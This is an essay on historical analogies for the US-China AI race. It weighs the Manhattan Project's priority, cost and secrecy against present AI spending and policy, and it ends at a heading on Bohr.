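# Historical analogies for the AI race between states: secrecy, scientists' dissent and preventive attack

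## Why AI is compared with the atomic bomb, and how to test the comparison

Historians, security scholars and officials often explain the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with earlier technology races. In such a race, states hurry to develop a technology because each fears that another will have it first. The comparison is most often with the development of the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1945. American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese scientists all worked on the bomb, but only the American programme, with British help, built one before the war ended.

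*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds that the nuclear analogy for AI dominates government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. It counts more than fifty other analogies, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. American officials have called for a new Manhattan Project, a reference to the wartime bomb programme. The analogy is attractive because two states lead the field and some people expect AI to change the balance of power between them. One mismatch is that private companies, not armies or ministries, build the leading AI systems.

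Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI could change the balance of power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work, could do AI research, so each generation of systems would help to build a better one. The end point would be superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If this happened fast, the first state to build superintelligence might get far ahead before its rivals could respond. It might then find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, and so remove the enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

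People dispute nearly every step of this argument. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to work even against a superintelligence, and others who think spying would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders may act on the fear whether or not it is sound. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the "race" is for now partly an American belief about China.

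### The competition in late 2026

American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, but not by much. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in data up to December 2025 that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which briefly ranked third in the world. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

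Neither the United States nor China has a single national AI project. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

Washington tries to restrain China mainly by limiting its access to hardware. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. The two governments also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and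 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

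### What scholars take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear field. Hatz searched two indexes of academic journals, a preprint server and the open web for work in English, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then checked reference lists for more. Each work had to have AI risk or governance as its main subject and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz excluded works that didn't discuss any nuclear case in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties cover particular AI uses.

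Those rules probably bias the sample slightly, because an author who studied the bomb closely, found no lessons in it and recommended nothing would not be among the 43. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether they should use it.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. The second is international security strategy, where authors borrow from deterrence theory. It includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The third is international institutions, where many authors ask mainly whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The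 fourth, which has the newest work, is domestic safety rules, such as the principle that a developer must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

The main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and the bomb are not much alike. Authors borrow concepts from nuclear history, most obviously deterrence, and draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to cement American dominance. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Authors also use the comparison to justify considering drastic policies, since serious people once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The differences can be informative too. Scholars who asked whether nuclear-style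 inspection would work for AI found that software is far harder to monitor than uranium, and some turned to monitoring chips instead.

This seems right for concepts and policy ideas, which don't need historical proof. But at least some of the warnings depend on a likeness between the two situations, which needs to be checked. For example, the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan because it distrusted a rival that was ahead. The plan's failure is a reason to expect trouble for a similar AI plan only if that kind of distrust is present again, which it may well be.

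### The general-purpose objection

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology used, like electricity, throughout the economy and society. Hatz cites Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour, among others, for this objection to the nuclear comparison. For the same reason, Hatz reports, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military AI.

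A bomb project has a clear finish line, a successful test, whereas AI developers can lead in one respect and trail in another. Chinese developers, under industry constraints and Beijing's policy, are competing along other lines of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A general-purpose technology also spreads through ordinary trade. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best in performance. Gibbons quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a capability.

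The objection defeats any argument that assumes AI is one device with one owner. It is much weaker against arguments about inputs, because a technology with many uses can still depend on a few chip factories. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that worries Rendall and colleagues, which is that one use, AI that improves AI, will matter more than all the others.

### A test for historical cases

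Judging the comparison claim by claim makes more sense than accepting or rejecting it whole. For each historical case, the questions are what it shows, which feature produced that result, and whether AI shares that feature.

Uranium ore is a good case for testing the comparison. By the end of the Second World War the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, as Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. They could not have kept that control in the long run, because low-grade ore is abundant and a determined state can mine its own. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from a few highly specialised factories, many of them in Taiwan. The abundance of ore is therefore no reason to think that controls on chips will soon fail, though they might fail for other reasons. A rival may learn to make the chips, rent them abroad, or copy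 a finished AI model. Hatz notes that the risk of copying has no direct nuclear parallel.

The comparison can suffer from selection bias if it relies on cases that are well known because of how they turned out. Writers on AI return to the same few famous episodes, which are famous largely because the technology worked and had large effects. Less has been written about weapons that disappointed, or about races in which the rival was barely competing. People who read only about the Manhattan Project will overestimate the chance that a feared technology proves decisive, and those who read only about air raids on reactors will overestimate how often states attack. A fairer sample has to include raids that governments planned and then abandoned, and some races that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

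Even if the atomic bomb is a well-chosen case, it is only one. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars in Hatz's review, raise this "n=1 problem", along with possible biases in the historical record. Nobody can test how events would have differed if one physicist had been missing in 1939. Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment because all five major powers in the war attempted it. That helps, but the attempts were hardly independent. The scientists began from the same published physics, in the same war, and Soviet spies took a great deal from the American and British work.

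Ord advises treating the story of the atomic bomb as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. Some circumstances have changed since Ord wrote in November 2022. He hoped then that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons. By September 2026, President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote.

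### Kinds of attack and kinds of target

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, for example by bombing a reactor that is years away from yielding a weapon. It makes a preemptive attack because it believes an enemy is about to attack, for example by bombing missiles while their crews fuel them for launch. People often use the words interchangeably, and a government that has just bombed another country has a reason to prefer "preemptive" because it sounds more like self-defence.

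AI could lead to either preventive or preemptive attacks. Rendall and colleagues point out that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before, and fear of a disarming first strike could make governments quick to attack preemptively in a crisis. A strike on a data centre to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence would be preventive, even if it felt urgent to the people ordering it.

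The attacker's target also matters. It may be foundational research, a bottleneck or finished weapons. Foundational research is the basic science behind a technology, including the laboratories and people who do it, before it becomes a production programme. A bottleneck is a scarce material, plant or machine without which a programme stalls. People can move between research and production. A physicist who publishes on fission at a university belongs to foundational research, but would become part of the production programme by taking a job running a state enrichment plant.

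Ord's chart of what an atomic bomb requires separates basic ideas, such as the chain reaction, from materials that took enormous factories to produce. An air force can wreck a factory but can do very little about an idea that has already been published. Ord judges that the news could not be contained after a French team published its chain-reaction results in the spring of 1939.

The AI equivalents are rough. Training methods and the researchers who devise them correspond to foundational research. Advanced chips, chip factories and data centres are the bottlenecks, and a trained model in military service is the nearest thing to a finished weapon. These categories overlap more than they did in the 1940s, because AI researchers need the same sort of chips for experiments that their companies need for the product. A raid on a data centre could therefore disrupt both research and production.

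### How an atomic bomb works

The bottlenecks in a bomb programme follow from a few facts of physics. In fission, a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

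A single fission releases far too little energy to matter. In a chain reaction, the neutrons it releases split more nuclei, which release more neutrons. If each fission causes *k* others, one fission grows to *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. With *k* = 2, eighty generations give about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb that takes less than a millionth of a second. At *k* = 1 the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor, and below 1 it dies out. A small lump loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain the reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain it.

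Natural uranium will not explode because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily. The two are isotopes, forms of one element with the same chemistry but slightly different weights, so engineers have to separate them by weight. They can spin uranium gas in centrifuges, force it through porous barriers or bend beams of charged atoms with magnets. According to Ord, this work, called enrichment, took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. A bomb is fairly simple to build with enough uranium-235. A gun barrel fires one piece into another, and together they exceed the critical mass.

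A state can avoid enriching uranium by making plutonium instead. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it changes over a few days into plutonium-239, which also splits readily. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium, though the dangerous radiation means they must do it by remote control. The hard part is designing the bomb, because plutonium from a reactor contains traces of plutonium-240, which would set off the reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. Designers instead have to use implosion, which means crushing a ball of plutonium inward with precisely shaped explosives.

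Making plutonium requires a reactor, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator. This is a material that slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split the rare uranium-235 nuclei. (A bomb has to use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat would push the uranium apart before the reaction got far.) The wartime programmes could use either graphite or heavy water, in which each hydrogen atom carries an extra neutron. Graphite is common, but it has to be exceptionally pure, and a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium. A heavy-water reactor needed only one or two tonnes, but very few plants made heavy water, and the main one was in Norway.

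## The Manhattan Project as a national priority, 1939–1945

The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years, after doing very little about it for the previous three. The change came when the government raised the project's state priority, which is the rank a government gives a project and shows in its money, people, materials and access to leaders. Atomic scientists got a hearing from the President in 1939, but they didn't get the money, people and materials until 1942.

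### Three slow years

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939, he and two fellow émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Over the next three years, the United States spent only $15 million on the whole effort.

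Scientists in Britain moved faster on theory than the Americans. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 might need only a pound or two of it. A French estimate from the year before was tens of tons. The British government formed a secret committee, code-named MAUD, to study the idea, and in July 1941 it reported that a bomb was practical. The Americans had not considered a bomb that relied on fast neutrons, as Frisch and Peierls's did.

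Britain sent the MAUD report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded. Oliphant then took the British results straight to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, eventually showed the report to Roosevelt. (Ord thinks Bush had until then helped to hold the programme back.)

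Large-scale funding still took another year. Ord dates major commitment from September 1942, when the army engineer Leslie Groves took charge and the programme received top priority for scarce materials. By then Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States was at war with Germany, so Oliphant's visit can't be the whole explanation. Ord admits that any list of influential individuals is biased towards people whose actions happened to have large effects.

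The MAUD scientists were roughly right about the weapon but greatly underestimated its cost. They expected 10 kilograms of uranium-235 to explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and, on Ord's figures, produced about 13,000 tons. They thought a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that.

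Optimistic cost estimates may have helped the project win approval. Ord compares the decision facing governments to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A state that spent heavily but not quite enough would get no weapon. If the estimates in 1941 had been accurate, Roosevelt would have had to knowingly risk an enormous sum before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and he might not have agreed.

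### Where the money went

From the discovery of fission to the end of the war, the American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The government spent over 100 times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about half a million people worked on it at some point.

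These numbers are large for a single weapon, but not for that war. The bomb cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and the armed forces spent nearly three times as much on clothing as on the bomb. Groves could claim steel and copper ahead of other users partly because the project's total demand was modest. People who invoke the Manhattan Project often confuse high priority with a large share of national resources.

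Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on production plants. Uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60%, and the plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, took 20%. All the scientific work, including the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, came to 8%. About two thirds of the total paid for building facilities and a third for running them.

Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the Americans paid for several at once. They also developed a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium one, in case either failed. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. A programme with less money would have had to choose early, and might have chosen wrongly.

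Ord separates "grind", the steady progress that money and ordinary labour can produce, from "insight", the sudden advances that depend on a few very talented people. Budgets understate the importance of insight, because scientists were cheap to hire but no government could have produced many more first-rate physicists within six years. The Americans had both strong universities and refugee scientists. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes left Germany shortly after Hitler took power.

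### Five programmes and one wartime bomb

Judged on scientific ideas alone, the United States was not the obvious favourite in the race in 1941. Ord's account of the five wartime programmes describes useful discoveries and surprising mistakes in nearly all of them.

| Country | Government commitment | Scientific progress | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from 1942 | Best reactor design; discovery of plutonium | Missed the fast-neutron bomb until Britain explained it |
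| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | First practical bomb concept | Wrong measurement of graphite; far fewer resources |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Theory of a plutonium bomb by July 1940 | Wrong measurement of graphite; inefficient reactor layouts |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | Correct measurement of graphite | German invasion; little uranium; wrong assumption about reactor layout |
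| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | About 100 researchers at work | Little uranium |

In April 1942 German physicists showed in a reactor experiment that they could produce more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans did. The work never became an industrial programme, because German leaders gave it low priority that year. Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

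Britain is perhaps the best evidence that ideas alone were not enough to build a bomb. Its scientists led the world on bomb theory in 1941 and then joined the American project, but Britain did not test a bomb of its own until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

The Americans won partly because they were the most committed, but they also had the largest economy and factories that enemy bombers could not reach. The Soviet government, by contrast, cut its programme while a German army was invading. American commitment also depended on British ideas, which helped to bring it about. The five cases show that understanding a weapon and paying to build it were separate achievements, and that the second was much rarer. A government that learns that a rival's scientists understand a technology has therefore learned only a little about whether the rival will build it.

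### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the commission's top recommendation, out of 32 according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

The proposal resembled the Manhattan Project less than its name implies. The government would have paid private AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts rather than building a central laboratory like Los Alamos. The closest similarity was in how the programme would get its materials. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which would put those orders ahead of others, much as Groves's rating did in 1942. Congress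 has not set up such a programme.

Officials adopted the Manhattan Project name for AI anyway. Gibbons recounts that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. Wright compared it with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

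The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving researchers AI tools, federal datasets and supercomputers, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. It is not an attempt to build AGI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists twelve projects, including work on fusion, RNA, geothermal energy and particle physics, which share $159 million and brought the first year's total to 297 projects. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, welcomes the mission as the start of a scientific revolution. That is a fair description of its ambition, which differs from the Manhattan Project's aim of building a weapon before a rival did.

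Trump's order for the Genesis Mission committed no money. About fifteen agencies have since promised more than $5 billion in total, and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for the office that runs the mission, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow at most about $468 million across three offices. Congress has not yet passed a budget, so the Energy Department is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting its impact.

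The administration has also sought savings elsewhere in science. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, its request would have taken the $1.2 billion from money that Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects. The same request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, by FedScoop's figures. Gil denies that the office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Groves did not have to argue over taking money from other programs.

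### The bomb's budget beside the companies'

For private spending on AI, the table compares the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta with the cost of the Manhattan Project. It assumes a 2026 US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

| Spending | Amount in a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb programme, 1939–42 average | $5 million | 0.004% |
| Bomb programme, 1944 | $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
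| Genesis Mission office, 2027 request | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.45% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 2026 | about $220 billion | 0.7% |
| The four companies together, 2026 | up to $740 billion | 2.3% |

Each company plans to spend a larger share of the economy than the bomb took in its most expensive year, and together they plan to spend nearly six times that share. The build-out could grow further. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) cites estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who projects $10.3 trillion of investment in data centres and related infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year.

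The request for the Genesis Mission office, by contrast, is about the same share of GDP as the United States spent on the bomb in the slow years. Matching the 1944 share would take about $130 billion a year. Measured by public spending, then, AI is roughly as high a priority as uranium was under Briggs. This comparison slightly understates the mission's funding because the office's request excludes other agencies' spending, but even the full $5 billion in a single year would be less than 0.02% of GDP.

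The company figures need more care because they include warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, so not all of the money is for AI. They also count only capital spending, whereas the Manhattan Project figure includes running costs. The four companies compete, so they pay several times over for similar things. The Manhattan Project duplicated work too, but Groves could move money from one method to another when a timetable slipped, and nobody can do that across separate companies such as Amazon and Meta.

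Global sales matter even more, because the companies expect to earn their money back, much of it from customers abroad. The bomb had no customers, so every dollar spent on it came out of what Americans could otherwise have spent on the war or on themselves. If the companies are right, their plans should be compared with world output, roughly $120 trillion, rather than US GDP. The plans come to about 0.6% of world output. If the companies are wrong, shareholders and lenders will bear most of the loss. Either way, the 2.3% of US GDP reflects what investors expect AI to earn and is only weak evidence that the state has made AI a priority.

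### The critics

The historian Adam Tooze bases an objection on this difference. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) notes that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but stopping the AI boom might. In Tooze's words, "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive the technology. Tooze also distrusts historical analogies because they tend to be comforting, and in this case everyone knows that the Manhattan Project worked and that the Allies won.

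In a longer version, published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), Tooze (2026) argues that the bomb project was a model of state industrial policy and opened an age of government-funded science, to which the Trump administration is hostile. AI, he writes, grew out of search engines and advertising. Its leading figures are businesspeople, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, others suspect them of protecting their market position.

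This argument is persuasive about who could stop the work, since Roosevelt could have ended the bomb project with an order and no one has that power over AI. It is less persuasive as a contrast between public and private work, because private companies also built much of the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government took the risk and owned the product, which is not the case with AI today.

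Gibbons worries more about how the Manhattan label affects policy. A crash programme puts speed first, but Gibbons thinks the US government needs space and time to deal with threats from advanced AI. Gibbons also points to the power of individuals. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might later use to harm millions.

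The most systematic criticism is older. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, list five conditions behind the bomb's success that they thought AI lacked:

- Physicists had worked out nearly all the basic science before 1942, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence.
- The bomb was a well-defined problem, and everyone would know when they had solved it.
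- Exile and war had gathered many of the world's experts in one country, and the government could put them to work on one goal.
- The funding was of a kind that only a rich state could provide, and probably only in wartime.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb gave the work its urgency.

Martin and Halina's argument about funding is out of date. They wrote that no AI project was near "Manhattan-like numbers", but seven years later single companies spend more than that without a war. Their first argument, that crash funding is risky where the principles are unknown, is also weaker now, because companies have made AI far more capable by spending heavily on computing without any agreed theory of intelligence. Their points about a clear goal and gathering experts still hold. The leading AI researchers work for rival companies, and no government has tried to put them all in one laboratory.

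Urgency is harder to judge. American officials speak of China as a deadly rival, but the two countries also trade and hold talks, which the United States and Germany were not doing in 1942.

Martin and Halina find one real similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI development. In both, building the technology is a different kind of success from managing it well. The bomb worked, but the scientists who objected to using it against cities did not prevail. Martin and Halina suggest that AI is better compared to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later.

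### What a state could add

Advocates of a government project can concede the point about money and still argue that only a state can supply the security, energy and speed that a race to AGI would need. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner predicted that between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, while a national-security project built a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed.

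The energy argument is probably the strongest. Large data centres need power stations and transmission lines, and even a company with unlimited money has to wait for permits. A government can offer federal land, shorten reviews and overrule local objections. The Manhattan Project put its enrichment plants in Tennessee partly because a federal agency already ran dams there. But a government could do all this for private companies without taking over their research.

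The security argument is that no company can hold off a determined foreign intelligence service. States can vet staff, classify documents and imprison people who leak them. These powers would help, though Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite them.

The US government's work on the bomb was extremely slow until September 1942 and then became extremely fast, with much the same scientists. In peacetime, Congress has spent most of a year deciding whether to give an AI programme $1.2 billion. A state AI project would be faster than the companies only if something like the emergency of 1942 had already persuaded politicians to stop arguing about its budget, and if researchers agreed to move to it.

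A state may not need to own the technology. Armed forces buy steel, jet engines and computers from private industry and keep only the last steps of a weapon secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government controls so much of the chain, from the enriched material to the finished bomb. If AI models are mainly an input, useful to an army only after it adds its own data and equipment, it should be enough to buy them from private companies and keep only the final military system secret. But if one model could by itself give its owner a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, no early stage would be harmless enough to leave in private hands, and the case for a state project would be much stronger.

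## Nuclear secrecy and Soviet espionage, 1939–1949

If better security is a reason to put AI under state control, the American government's record of keeping atomic secrets matters. It kept them fairly well from Germany and Japan but very badly from the Soviet Union. Physicists began the secrecy in 1939, when hardly any American official had heard of fission.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard had worried about secrecy since he thought of the chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results among themselves and publish nothing. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right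 about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. Szilard himself nearly gave up, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about the discovery of fission.

In January 1939 Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to talk to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought the possibility was remote, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

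On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he correctly guessed was working on fission. He suggested that physicists might have to keep some results private, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

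Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the editor to hold them back. Fermi disliked this but went along with the majority. Once the French paper came out, he thought no secret was left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the number that mattered.

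Szilard's friends now worked out a scheme, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled to Paris on 31 March. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who was first, but editors would delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to stop publishing. Almost all the campaigners were refugees. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, explains that American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as a military matter.

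Joliot-Curie refused within a week. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees with no great standing. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. The French also expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. They didn't believe that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. An American press release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so they thought the secret was already leaking.

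Columbia gave up soon afterwards, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had shared them in confidence. On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number makes a chain reaction plausible. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

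Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. That may be too generous, because the idea of a chain reaction was easy once people knew about fission. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had it within about a week of one another. But measuring the neutrons was much harder, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were then attempting it. A pact between them could probably have kept the result out of print for months, but not years.

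### Self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked the government's Uranium Committee to act. He proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they hadn't yet made their names. (AI companies now have a similar arrangement, paying researchers very well and restricting what they publish.) In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, which they had already begun to do paper by paper.

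| Result, 1940 | Physicists | Why a rival would want it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor of graphite and uranium should work | Szilard | A reason to start building reactors | Szilard asked the journal to hold it |
| How uranium absorbs neutrons | Anderson | Data for reactor design | Anderson held back a thesis already in proof |
| Graphite absorbs very few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi | A cheap moderator | Fermi kept it secret, under protest |
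| A reactor should produce a new element that splits | Turner | The plutonium route to a bomb | Turner delayed publication at Szilard's request |
| Discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium | McMillan and Abelson | A clue to plutonium | The *Physical Review* printed it in June |

McMillan and Abelson had not seen that neptunium had anything to do with fission. Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin with a new seat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, while the German army was overrunning France, Breit and his colleagues controlled everything that American journals published on the subject, without any help from the government. Official press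 censorship was also voluntary. From 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and magazines to avoid details of atomic energy.

The graphite figure is the best evidence that the physicists' secrecy worked. German scientists measured graphite later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists also measured graphite correctly and published their result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without anyone in Germany noticing. Perhaps the Germans would have paid more attention to Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize.

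Keeping Turner's idea secret was much more effective against the Soviet Union than against Germany. German physicists had worked out the plutonium bomb for themselves by July 1940, while Soviet scientists learned about plutonium only in 1943, from spies.

Katja Grace's research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined whether one far-sighted scientist, Szilard, had reduced the risk from a new technology. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the results. Szilard's 1934 patent neither kept the chain reaction secret nor interested the military. His later efforts probably slowed the German project, but that may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Hatz reads Grace as finding limited or ambiguous success at best. That seems about right for the effect on the war, but Szilard's organising was remarkable for someone with no job or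 official position.

### Bohr's case for open science

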